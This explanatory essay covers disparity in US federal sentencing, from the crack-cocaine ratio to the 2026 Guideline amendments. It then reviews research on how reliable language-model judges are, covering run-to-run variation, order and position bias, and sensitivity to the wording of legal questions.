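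The issue in *Kimbrough v. United States* was whether judges had to accept the ratio once the Guidelines were advisory. Derrick Kimbrough pleaded guilty in Virginia to dealing crack and powder cocaine and to a gun offence. His guideline range was 19 to 22½ years, but would have been only about 8 to 9 years if all the cocaine had been powder. The trial judge thought the crack guidelines unjust and imposed 15 years, the lowest sentence the statutes allowed. In December 2007 the Supreme Court upheld the sentence by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the Commission had not based the crack ranges on past sentences or its own expertise, so judges owed those ranges less deference.

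In 2009 the Court confirmed that judges could substitute their own ratio, which let them correct an error they had all been repeating but also let them differ again. One judge could use 20 to 1 and a colleague in the same courthouse 1 to 1, while a third kept to the official table.

The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the thresholds for crack to 28 and 280 grams, a powder-to-crack ratio of about 18 to 1. Senators chose this ratio as a compromise between equal treatment and a larger gap, and did not base it on any finding about the drug. People sentenced before the reform could not benefit from it until Congress allowed them to in 2018. The drug table in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) still follows the 2010 ratio, with the top level starting at 450 kilograms of powder or 25.2 kilograms of crack.

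### Money as the measure of fraud

For fraud and theft, the Guidelines measure seriousness mainly by how much money victims lost or the offender meant them to lose, whichever is greater. The loss table can add as many as 30 levels to a starting level of 6 or 7. Its defenders point out that judges can agree on a dollar figure more easily than on how blameworthy an offender is, and that bigger frauds usually do more harm.

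But people who cause equal losses can differ greatly in guilt. Suppose a broker spends years cheating clients out of $2.5 million and keeps the money. A junior accountant, on a manager's orders, falsifies one report that costs shareholders $2.5 million, and gains nothing. Both start at level 7 and receive 16 more levels for the loss, which gives a first offender 46 to 57 months. Adjustments for their roles can separate the two by a few levels, but the loss affects the sentence much more.

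In 2006 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, sentenced Richard Adelson, a company president who had joined an accounting fraud late. Because the company's shares had lost so much value, the Guidelines called for life in prison. Rakoff imposed three and a half years and criticised the Guidelines' "fetish with absolute arithmetic". The Commission narrowed the definition of intended loss in 2015 but kept the loss table's basic design.

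### Conduct beyond the conviction

The Guidelines base the offence level on "relevant conduct", which can include related acts that no prosecutor charged. The judge only has to find that these acts more likely than not happened. Suppose juries convict two first offenders of selling 100 grams of powder cocaine each, and the judge finds that one of them probably sold another 2 kilograms in the same scheme. Under the current table, that offender faces 63 to 78 months and the other faces 21 to 27. Whether these are like cases depends on whether courts should punish only the crime of conviction or everything the offender did.

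The commissioners chose to base sentences on actual conduct partly to limit prosecutors' power. If the sentence depended only on the charge, a prosecutor could set it by choosing the charge. Critics objected that the government could now fail to prove a charge at trial and still obtain a longer sentence based on the same conduct.

Police found crack in Vernon Watts's kitchen and two loaded guns in a bedroom closet. A jury convicted him of the drug offence but acquitted him of using a gun in connection with it. The judge raised his offence level by 2 for the guns anyway. In 1997 the Supreme Court allowed this because an acquittal establishes only that the jurors had a reasonable doubt.

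In a later case the increase was much larger. An Indiana jury convicted Dayonta McClinton of robbing a pharmacy but acquitted him of killing a fellow robber. The range for the robbery alone was about 5 to 6 years, but the judge found McClinton responsible for the death and imposed 19 years. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, several justices noted that the Commission was considering the issue.

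In April 2024 the Commission voted to exclude acquitted conduct from the guideline range, and the change took effect that November, 27 years after the *Watts* decision. The exclusion covers only acquittals in federal court, and does not apply if the same conduct also helps establish the offence of conviction. It directly affects few people, since only 286 of the about 64,000 offenders sentenced in federal courts in fiscal year 2022 had been acquitted of any charge or had one reduced to a lesser offence at trial. Judges may still consider acquitted conduct when choosing a sentence within or outside the range, and uncharged conduct still counts towards the range.

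### Personal circumstances

Congress told the Commission to make the Guidelines neutral about race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status, and to treat education, job skills, employment, and family and community ties as generally inappropriate reasons for imprisoning someone or lengthening a term. The Commission went further and called most of these facts, along with age and mental condition, "not ordinarily relevant" to sentencing above or below the range. Two people who committed the same fraud with the same record therefore belonged in the same range, even if only one was raising three children alone.

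The best defence of this policy is that a judge who gives credit for a degree, a steady job and a stable family will give it mostly to people who are already well off. Many judges still thought the policy cruel or unwise, because prison can harm an offender's children and because work and family affect the chance of reoffending.

In 2010 the Commission accepted that age, mental condition and military service could justify a departure in unusual cases. By then *Booker* had given judges room to weigh an offender's history and character. In November 2025 the Commission eliminated departures. A judge now calculates the range, on which personal circumstances still have little effect, and then considers those circumstances when deciding whether to follow it.

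### The prosecutor's share

Limiting judges' discretion made prosecutors' choices more important. A prosecutor can file or drop a charge that carries a mandatory minimum, agree with the defence on the weight of drugs, or ask for a lower sentence for an offender who cooperated. Under binding Guidelines, both sides could predict the effect of each concession fairly well. More than nine in ten federal convictions come from guilty pleas, so bargaining affects most sentences.

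For example, a drug dealer at level 26 with no record faces 63 to 78 months. If the dealer had a gun, the Guidelines add 2 levels, which raises the bottom of the range by 15 months. If the prosecutor instead files and proves a separate charge of carrying the gun during the drug crime, the law adds at least 60 months.

Ilene Nagel, a member of the first Commission, and the law professor Stephen Schulhofer studied plea bargaining in the early years of the Guidelines. They estimated that lawyers evaded the Guidelines in roughly 20% to 35% of guilty-plea cases. Some of this bargaining made sentences more lenient, which both sides may have thought just. But an audit that compares sentences with the official ranges would miss this bargaining, because the lawyers had already altered the facts that determined the range.

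*Federal Sentencing Disparity*, a 2015 Bureau of Justice Statistics working paper by Rhodes, Kling and colleagues, looked for signs of this in drug weights. Recorded amounts of powder cocaine clustered around 500 grams, the threshold for the five-year minimum. The researchers thought the more likely explanation was that prosecutors had little reason to prove a larger amount once they had enough for the minimum, though half a kilogram may also be a common size of deal.

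The economist Cody Tuttle used the 2010 reform to separate these explanations. When the threshold for a ten-year crack sentence rose from 50 to 280 grams, cases began to cluster just above 280, an amount dealers had no obvious reason to prefer. The increase in these cases was larger for Black and Hispanic defendants. This is strong evidence that a threshold can affect the facts officials record.

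Judges sometimes offset prosecutors' choices. Rhodes and colleagues describe a study by Brian Johnson of people arrested between 2003 and 2005, in which reducing the charge shortened sentences by less than the change in the guideline range implied. Good records of bargaining before 1987 are also scarce. The evidence shows that prosecutors have considerable influence over sentences, but not how much of it the Guidelines created.

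### Race under binding and advisory rules

In 2004 the Commission reviewed fifteen years of the Guidelines. It concluded that the Guidelines and mandatory minimums did more harm to Black offenders than the factors judges had considered just before 1987. It also found that the crack rule alone contributed more to the gap between Black and white offenders' average sentences than any possible discrimination by judges.

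But binding rules may also have restrained some judges. In *Free at Last?* (2013), Yang found that the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew by almost two months, or about 4% of the average sentence, after *Booker*. Rhodes and colleagues, using only data from after the ruling, report a similar-sized increase between 2005 and 2012.

The researchers compared Black and white citizens who fell in the same box of the sentencing table. To combine different boxes, they measured sentences in standard deviations from each box's average. Their largest group was 76,405 men whose cases involved no drugs or weapons and no credit for cooperation. In this group, white men's sentences fell by 0.22 standard deviations over the period and Black men's by about a third as much, so the racial gap grew by 0.15. Across eight groups of men, the gap grew by an average of 0.17, and adjusting for age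 and education barely changed this. The researchers found no comparable disadvantage for Black women.

Race is correlated with many other facts about a person's life, and Rhodes and colleagues do not claim to have isolated prejudice. Judges who have more freedom to consider employment or family may produce a racial gap without any hostility to Black offenders. The size of the gap differed from judge to judge, which is better evidence of unequal treatment. Judges receive a roughly random mix of cases, so unrecorded differences between Black and white offenders can't easily explain why some judges were much harsher on Black offenders than others were.

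Other researchers doubt that *Booker* made the racial gap worse. Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi followed cases from arrest and found that Black men received sentences almost 10% longer than white men arrested for similar crimes. Most of this gap came from the first charges that prosecutors filed, especially charges with mandatory minimums, and they found no evidence that *Booker* had widened it. Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach also studied the changes in judges' discretion, and Rhodes and colleagues read their results as showing that court rulings had little effect on racial disparity.

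The main disagreement is over where the comparison should start. Rhodes and colleagues start from the final guideline box, and object that the initial charges in the Marshals Service's records describe the crimes too broadly. Starr and Rehavi start earlier because prosecutors help decide which box an offender ends up in. Rhodes and colleagues found that prosecutors' behaviour changed little between 2003 and 2012, so prosecutors are unlikely to have caused the growing gap. But behaviour that stays the same can still be unequal, and in 2012 courts imposed a mandatory minimum in 26% of Black offenders' cases and 16% of white offenders'.

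Comparing offenders within the same box also leaves out any unfairness in the table itself. A Black offender with 50 grams of crack and a white offender with 5 kilograms of powder once belonged in the same box, so equal sentences for them would have shown no racial disparity. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude built-in differences from their analysis. Their results are therefore compatible with the Commission's 2004 review. Loosening the rules may have let some judges treat Black offenders worse than white offenders in the same box, even though the rules had been putting many Black offenders in the wrong box.

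### The amendments of 2026

The U.S. Sentencing Commission normally revises the Guidelines once a year. It publishes proposals, takes comments, votes and sends amendments to Congress by May 1. The amendments take effect on November 1 unless Congress intervenes. Its *Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments Published December 2025* (2025) included a simpler loss table, credit for rehabilitation before sentencing and changes to the rules on methamphetamine.

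On April 16, the U.S. Sentencing Commission adopted seven amendments in 20 minutes without a dissenting vote (*Public Meeting* transcript, 2026). One deleted 26 provisions that no court had applied in five years, some dating from 1987. Another simplified the rules for people convicted on several counts. The Commission adopted neither the simpler loss table nor the credit for rehabilitation.

It did adjust the existing loss table for inflation, for the first time since 2015. For a first offender who starts at level 7 and commits a $600,000 fraud, the old table added 14 levels, giving a range of 37 to 46 months. The table in force since November 1, 2026 adds 12, giving 30 to 37 months. Prices rose by 36% between 2014 and 2025, so $600,000 in 2025 was worth about $441,000 in 2014 money, and the old table added 12 levels for a loss of that size. Inflation had therefore made the punishment for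 the same real loss harsher, although no one had decided that it should be.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessments for 2026 Guideline Amendments* (2026) estimated that the adjustment would have shortened 23% of sentences under the fraud guideline in fiscal year 2024 (1,209 of 5,236), from an average of 35 months to 28. Bishop's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* (2026) reports that the affected share would have risen to 66% with the addition of the rejected restructuring, which would have halved the number of tiers.

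Resch (2026), in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, calls the adjustment "maintenance, not reform" and notes that people already sentenced under the old thresholds cannot benefit. Law360's *Why Wait?* reports that some defendants benefited early because their lawyers persuaded judges to take the coming changes into account before November. For a few months, a fraud sentence could therefore depend on whether the judge accepted this argument. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) had proposed adjusting the thresholds every year, which would prevent long delays between adjustments.

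The Commission adopted no amendment on methamphetamine purity. The drug table still treats 1 gram of pure methamphetamine like 10 grams of a mixture containing it. The original idea was that purer drugs indicated a seller closer to the source. But most methamphetamine is now extremely pure, according to Sentencing Matters Substack's *The U.S. Sentencing Commission’s Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments*, so purity is now a weak sign of the seller's role.

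The rule can also make sentences depend on a laboratory test. If a first offender sells 2 kilograms of methamphetamine that is 95% pure and a laboratory establishes the purity, the level is 36 and the range is 188 to 235 months. Without a test, the court can treat the drug as a mixture, which gives level 32 and a range of 121 to 151 months. Filter's *Feds Seek Public Comment on Meth Sentencing, Untouched for Decades* reports that testing is more common near the border and varies widely across the country. The detailed rule creates disparity here because officials in different places collect different facts about the same drug.

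Nearly half of federal drug-trafficking cases involve methamphetamine, so the delay affects many people. The Commission had also proposed a change in the previous year's cycle but never voted on it. Many judges already sentence below the range. The Sentencing Project (2026), a group that campaigns for shorter sentences, reports that the average sentence for a methamphetamine mixture was 83 months, compared with an average guideline minimum of 116. The group sees this as a sign that judges think the range is too high, though reductions for cooperation probably explain part of the difference.

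The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) announces a general evaluation of the Guidelines ahead of their 40th anniversary. It does not list methamphetamine or the loss table among the priorities for the next round of amendments.

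## Repeated runs and the order of options

Federal judges who worked from the same table still differed from one another. Using one model for every case removes differences between judges, but the model can still give a different verdict on the same file when run again. It can also give the same verdict every time because of something irrelevant, such as the order in which the file lists the parties. Testing whether a model repeats its verdicts therefore doesn't show whether irrelevant details affect them.

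### Why identical runs can differ

Some of the variation comes from the temperature setting. At temperature 0, identical prompts should give identical answers, but on commercial services they sometimes don't.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

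A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chips add numbers. When two word fragments are almost equally likely, the resulting rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer continues from there. The verdict on a claim can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time. Thinking Machines also explains how to write software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, which would remove this cause.

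Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how much verdicts still vary at temperature 0 with a fixed model version. Four model judges compared each pair of chatbot answers ten times, using identical prompts. On one benchmark, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons on average. The model gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of comparisons, and in the other 12.5% any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The average rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and depended partly on the benchmark.

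The totals hardly changed between runs, and no chatbot that beat the baseline in one run lost to it in another. That is reassuring for someone ranking chatbots, but less so for a claimant, who has only one case. An agency could approve the same share of claims every month even if a second run would have changed which claimants won.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested models on 500 legal disputes distilled from real cases, each with facts, competing arguments and two parties. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each sometimes named a different winner when given the identical question again at temperature 0.

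### Measuring repetition and order

The simplest measure of test-retest reliability is the share of cases in which a judge repeats its verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, use Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for verdicts that match by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If half of all verdicts favour each side, two verdicts picked at random will disagree half the time. A judge whose runs disagree on 3% of cases then has an alpha of 1 − 0.03/0.5, or 0.94.

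To test for order, researchers run each case twice and swap the options the second time. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the winner changes. Norman and colleagues calculate position bias from the same kind of paired runs:

position bias = |share of verdicts for the first-listed option − 0.5|

Each option comes first once, so a judge that always picks a winner and ignores order scores 0. One that always picks the first option scores 0.5.

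A judge can have a high flip rate and no position bias. Suppose it sees each pair of options in both orders and must pick a winner each time. If it picks the first-listed option both times in a share *a* of cases and the second-listed option both times in a share *b*, its flip rate is *a* + *b* and its position bias is |*a* − *b*|/2. If *a* and *b* are both 20%, swapping the options changes 40% of the verdicts, but the position bias is zero because the two leanings cancel out.

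### Twenty-one model judges

Norman and colleagues tested 21 model judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, with verdicts from human experts. JudgeBench has 350 items in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They set the temperature to 0 throughout and turned off caching for the repeated runs so that the services could not return stored answers.

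Most judges repeated themselves well. Test-retest reliability averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. Position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Here are some of the judges:

| Judge | Reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
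| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.935 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B had both the highest reliability on MT-Bench and the largest position bias. An auditor who only repeated the prompts would have ranked it the best judge. MiniMax M2.7 had almost the same flip rate as Qwen on MT-Bench but very little position bias. Its reliability was the lowest, so some of its flips were probably run-to-run variation unrelated to order.

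The position bias figures need some care. If a judge must pick a winner, position bias can't exceed half the flip rate, but Qwen's position bias of 0.192 is slightly higher than its flip rate of 0.189. The two numbers come from separate runs, and MT-Bench allows ties, which count for neither option. Frequent ties could therefore move the first option's share away from 0.5 even if order had no effect. The flip rate is easier to interpret and supports the same conclusion about Qwen, which had the highest flip rate on MT-Bench and the second highest on JudgeBench.

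Repeatability also depends on the test setup. Claude Haiku 4.5 was by far the steadiest judge in Ayyagari's experiment but slightly below average in this one. Ayyagari did not block caching and acknowledges that stored answers may have made the judges look steadier than they were.

The researchers turned off or minimized the models' reasoning, used a single prompt template, and tested no model released after March 2026. Their finding that longer answers had almost no advantage, for example, may not hold with another template. The judges also compared chatbot answers, which is quite different from deciding whether a driver took reasonable care.

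### What 85% agreement means

A judge that repeats itself and ignores order may still disagree with people. The usual measure is the percentage of verdicts that match, which can flatter a useless judge. If claimants win 90% of cases, a judge that always finds for the claimant will match 90% of the verdicts without reading a single file. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

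The expected agreement comes from how often each side gives each verdict. In this example it is 90%, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9), or zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human verdict 85% of the time, but its kappa was 0.48. The two measures differed by at least 34 points for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third because there are three verdicts: the first answer, the second answer or a tie. But with that figure, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, so chance explains only a small part of the gap.

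Ties probably explain most of the rest. The 85% leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, whereas kappa seems to include them. If chance agreement is a third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement over all the comparisons. The results on RewardBench, which has no ties, fit this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the benchmark's labels 95.6% of the time. If chance agreement is one half, that implies a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.90.

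The 85% therefore applies to comparisons in which people had a clear preference, but the difficult cases under a vague standard are those in which they don't.

Agreement also varied with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench, so a judge that matches preferences well may still be poor at identifying the correct answer.

### Why close cases flip

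Suppose *m* measures how strongly the merits favour the claimant, with negative values favouring the defendant, and the prompt order favours whichever party comes first by an amount *p*. The model finds for the claimant if the total is above zero, which is *m* + *p* when the claimant comes first and *m* − *p* when the claimant comes second. Changing the order therefore flips the verdict only in close cases, where *m* is between −*p* and *p*. Rounding differences work the same way, except that they are much smaller and have no fixed direction.

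Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found this pattern with 15 model judges and over 150,000 evaluations. They first checked that the judges gave fairly stable answers to repeated prompts, then swapped the options. In an extreme case, on a set of software tasks, Claude 3 Haiku gave its most common answer in 90% of repeated runs but picked the same winner in both orders only 23% of the time. Judges were much more likely to pick the same winner in both orders when one answer was clearly better.

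Part of that relationship comes from the method, though. Shi and colleagues estimated the difference in quality from the model judges' own verdicts and counted a flipped pair as a tie, so a judge that flips often will make the two answers look more equal than they are.

A test by LechMazur (2026) avoids this problem by having model judges compare deliberately similar pairs, two lightly edited versions of the same story, in both orders. Among the pairs in which a model gave decisive answers, reversing the order changed the median model's choice 45% of the time. For GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, the rate was 66%, compared with the 11% that Norman and colleagues found on ordinary chatbot answers with reasoning off. On average, the models picked the story they saw first 63% of the time. These figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical rate, because few real disputes are as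 evenly balanced as two edits of one story. They do show that more reasoning does not reliably prevent order from affecting a model's choice.

The accuracy of models' verdicts also suggests that flips occur in close cases. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small open models on JudgeBench. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model. The model's first answer was right 47–51% of the time when swapping the order changed the verdict, which is about chance, and 60–69% of the time when it did not. A flip is therefore a useful warning, but a verdict that survives the swap can easily be wrong.

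Even a single model's order bias does not always favour the same position. GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second answer in one of Shi and colleagues' benchmarks and towards the first in the other. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for JEV, a model that the paper compares with language models on political science tasks. JEV picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated comparisons. Swapping the order changed 8.8% of its verdicts in one study and 8.5% in another, but it leaned clearly towards the second option only in the former study. A single measurement of such a judge's bias therefore cannot be used to correct its verdicts everywhere.

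### Order inside a rubric

Order may still matter when a judge scores a single text against a rubric. There is no second text to swap, but the prompt lists the possible scores, and often several criteria, in some order.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with a five-point rubric. The researchers varied the order of the scores in the rubric so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge that ignores order should then choose each position 20% of the time. On summaries of news articles, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position (28%) over the last (17%). The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to 20% for both.

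Moving a criterion to another place in the prompt also changed its average score by up to 0.8 of a point on the five-point scale. In a driving rubric, for example, the mark for slowing down before a crossing could depend on whether the prompt mentioned headlights first.

Such changes can affect which candidate wins. Xu and colleagues found that the top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts when rankings were averaged over ten different orders of the scores instead of based on the usual order. Some of these changes may only reflect ties, which are likely when four candidates receive whole-number scores from 1 to 5.

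Most simple remedies for order bias failed. Changing the temperature had no effect, and asking for more reasoning had no consistent effect. Telling the model to ignore the order reduced the bias by about 1%. In one setup in the Collective Intelligence Project's post *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an instruction against bias overcorrected, and the model went from more balanced choices to choosing option A only 26.6% of the time.

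Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, worked better, cutting the bias by about a third. Averaging over different orders also helped. Among the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave. Averaging ten runs in the usual order gave only 8% of the ten-order improvement, because the repeated runs mostly contained the same error.

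### Legal disputes and newer models

The evidence closest to a courtroom comes from *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), in which models decided legal disputes after reading arguments from two AI advocates. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model tended to favour the party presented first, while Claude Haiku and two Mistral models tended to favour the second. Several of these models showed this order effect with reasoning switched on.

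Some of the changes came from a consistent leaning and others from general instability when the input changed slightly. An older experiment in *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) found that models predicting court judgments favoured whichever side's evidence came last, so the order of the exhibits may matter as well as the order of the parties.

Results from October 2026 suggest that order sensitivity still varies greatly between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same position in both orders on 795 comparisons of article summaries, and 794 of those picks were for the second position. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on only 106 comparisons, split 68 to 38 between the two positions. The same Haiku model was almost perfectly repeatable in Ayyagari's test, which used different material.

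None of these order tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may flip less often, at least on questions with a correct answer, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had low flip rates on JudgeBench. This would still need to be checked, since GPT-5.4 was a leading model in the spring and had the highest flip rate on the near-identical stories.

### A tribunal that lists the claimant first

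Suppose a tribunal uses a model judge to decide 1,000 claims about reasonable care. In 800 of them, the order of the parties makes no difference, and the claimant wins half. In 160 of the other 200, whichever party is listed first wins, and in the remaining 40, whichever party is listed second wins. The flip rate is 20%, and the position bias is (0.16 − 0.04)/2, or 0.06.

Let the reference answer be what an appeal court would decide. Assume that this court would agree with the model on the 800 claims and would find for the claimant in half of the 160 and half of the 40. The tribunal's results then depend on how it lists the parties:

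| Listing | Claimant wins | Wrong verdicts for claimants | Wrong verdicts for defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant always first | 560 | 80 | 20 |
| Defendant always first | 440 | 20 | 80 |
| Random order (average) | 500 | 50 | 50 |

Every way of listing the parties produces 100 wrong verdicts. With a random order, the errors favour each side equally, so the order sensitivity is noise. If the claimant always comes first, as is natural when a clerk copies the names from the claim form, four-fifths of the errors favour claimants, so the order sensitivity is bias. Fixing the order in this way relocates bias without changing the model.

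A repeatability test would favour the biased tribunal over the even-handed one. The biased tribunal always puts the claimant first, so resubmitting a file gives the same verdict, apart from small rounding effects. In the even-handed tribunal, the clerk draws a new order each time, so resubmitting all the files changes about 100 verdicts, half of the 200 that depend on the order.

The tribunal could instead run every claim in both orders. This doubles the number of runs but identifies the 200 sensitive claims. With an open model, the tribunal might be able to skip some of the second runs, because Shaik and colleagues could partly predict flips from the model's internal activity during the first run. Their predictor ranked a flipping pair above a stable one 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

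Researchers who compare AI systems can count a flipped pair as a tie, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does, or leave it out. A tribunal still has to decide the sensitive claims after finding them, and most claims need a winner. A third run in one of the two orders would usually just repeat the model's earlier answer in that order, so whoever chose the order would choose the winner.

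One rule would require the claimant to win in both orders, since the claimant has the burden of proof. Claimants would then win 400 cases, and all 100 wrong verdicts would go against people with good claims. A flip shows only that the model's verdict is sensitive to order, and the evidence may still be quite clear to a person. The rule therefore differs from the ordinary legal doctrine it resembles, under which a claim fails if the evidence is evenly balanced.

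The tribunal could also ask the model for a probability instead of a verdict and average the probabilities from the two orders. If the model gives the claimant an 80% chance when listed first and 30% when listed second, the average is 55% and the claimant wins. This works well if being listed first helps each party equally, but it can leave a slight bias if it helps one party more.

Or the tribunal could send the 200 claims to human judges. These claims are a fifth of the original caseload and probably include many of the hardest ones, and each outcome would again depend partly on which judge got the file.

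## The wording of the question and of the case

A tribunal can set the order in which a prompt lists the parties, but someone still has to write the question, and the parties write much of the case file. There are many ways to word both without changing the standard or the facts. Like order, wording should matter most in close cases, and vague standards produce many of these. They also make bad wording hard to spot, because people may not agree on which answers are wrong.

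### A trampoline and a robbery

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline in a client's yard, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden edge. When he was sued over a child's injury, he asked his insurer to pay for his defence. The policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it. The trial judge consulted dictionaries and decided that the work was not landscaping.

Snell appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, where Judge Kevin Newsom spent hours on the meaning of "landscaping". Some definitions centred on plants, which would exclude walkways, and others on appearance, which would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement. Photographs of the trampoline made Newsom doubt that it was landscaping, but he could not say why.

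A law clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It answered that the word meant altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and gave paths, fences and water features as examples. It answered yes when asked directly whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. Google's Bard answered that this depended on how broadly one defined the word.

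These answers did not affect the outcome. Alabama law treats an insurance application as part of the policy, and Snell had denied on his application that he did any work on recreational or playground equipment, so the court ruled for the insurer. Newsom joined the ruling and described the experiment in a separate opinion, with the full answers in an appendix. He suggested that judges consider chatbots as one aid alongside dictionaries.

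In response to the first question, the chatbot gives a definition and a person applies it. In response to the second, the chatbot gives the verdict, which makes it a language model judge. Newsom later decided that the first was the proper question. But a definition can leave the hard part of the case unresolved, since ChatGPT's list included fences but not play equipment. It can also omit a common usage, as when ChatGPT defined "toboggan" only as a sled, although in the American South it can mean a stocking cap.

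Even the detailed sentencing guidelines contain vague standards. The robbery guideline adds 2 levels if the robber "physically restrained" someone. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit considered whether this phrase covered Joseph Deleon, who had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. At least four appeals courts required more than a pointed gun, while five, including the Eleventh Circuit, did not.

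Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", ten times each. The answers differed slightly in phrasing but repeatedly mentioned bodily force, devices such as handcuffs, and physical barriers. Newsom called this a "common core" and found the small differences reassuring, because people asked on the street would also phrase their definitions differently. Newsom concluded that pointing a gun was not physical restraint, but earlier decisions bound the court, so it upheld the 2 levels.

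Thirty answers to the same question can show how much the answers vary when it is repeated, but not whether they would change if it were reworded. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman point out in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that Newsom never varied the prompt. The core of the answers also left room for argument. Several of Claude's answers listed blocking someone's path as a form of restraint, and another appeals court had upheld the same sentence increase for robbers who pointed guns and blocked a victim's path.

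In March 2025 Nielsen and colleagues asked two models the trampoline question ten times each. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice. Gemini, which had replaced Bard before the court published its opinion, leaned towards no all ten times. Anyone who asked only one model would have seen consistent answers and no sign that the other disagreed.

The researchers partly blame the chat window, which shows one answer from one model at a time. They recommend ChainForge, an open-source tool that sends several wordings to several models as often as the user likes, and saves every prompt and answer in a file that others can reload. Another of their tools highlights matching sentences across the answers. A judge could use these tools to check whether a verdict depends on the wording, but not to decide which wording is right.

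They also worry that judges will turn to chatbots mainly in hard cases, where the answers are least reliable. They cite John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, who studied a court in Shenzhen and found that judges decided first and then asked a model to justify the decision.

### Nine ways to ask about coverage

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested wording systematically, using 138 short insurance disputes from a 2023 survey by Brandon Waldon and colleagues. In one dispute, a minor accident damages a driver's GPS unit, and the policy covers "car accessories". The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute in nine formats, at temperature 0. The table gives the share of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute in which each format produced the opposite of the verdict that most formats produced:

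| Question | Against the majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Options: A. not covered, B. covered | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Options: A. covered, B. not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

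In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations, at least one format reversed the verdict. This test is harsh because a model that consistently misread just one format would fail on every dispute. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave its less common verdict in 18% of its answers. When the four formats that caused the most reversals were excluded, it gave the same verdict in all the remaining formats for 92 of the 138 disputes.

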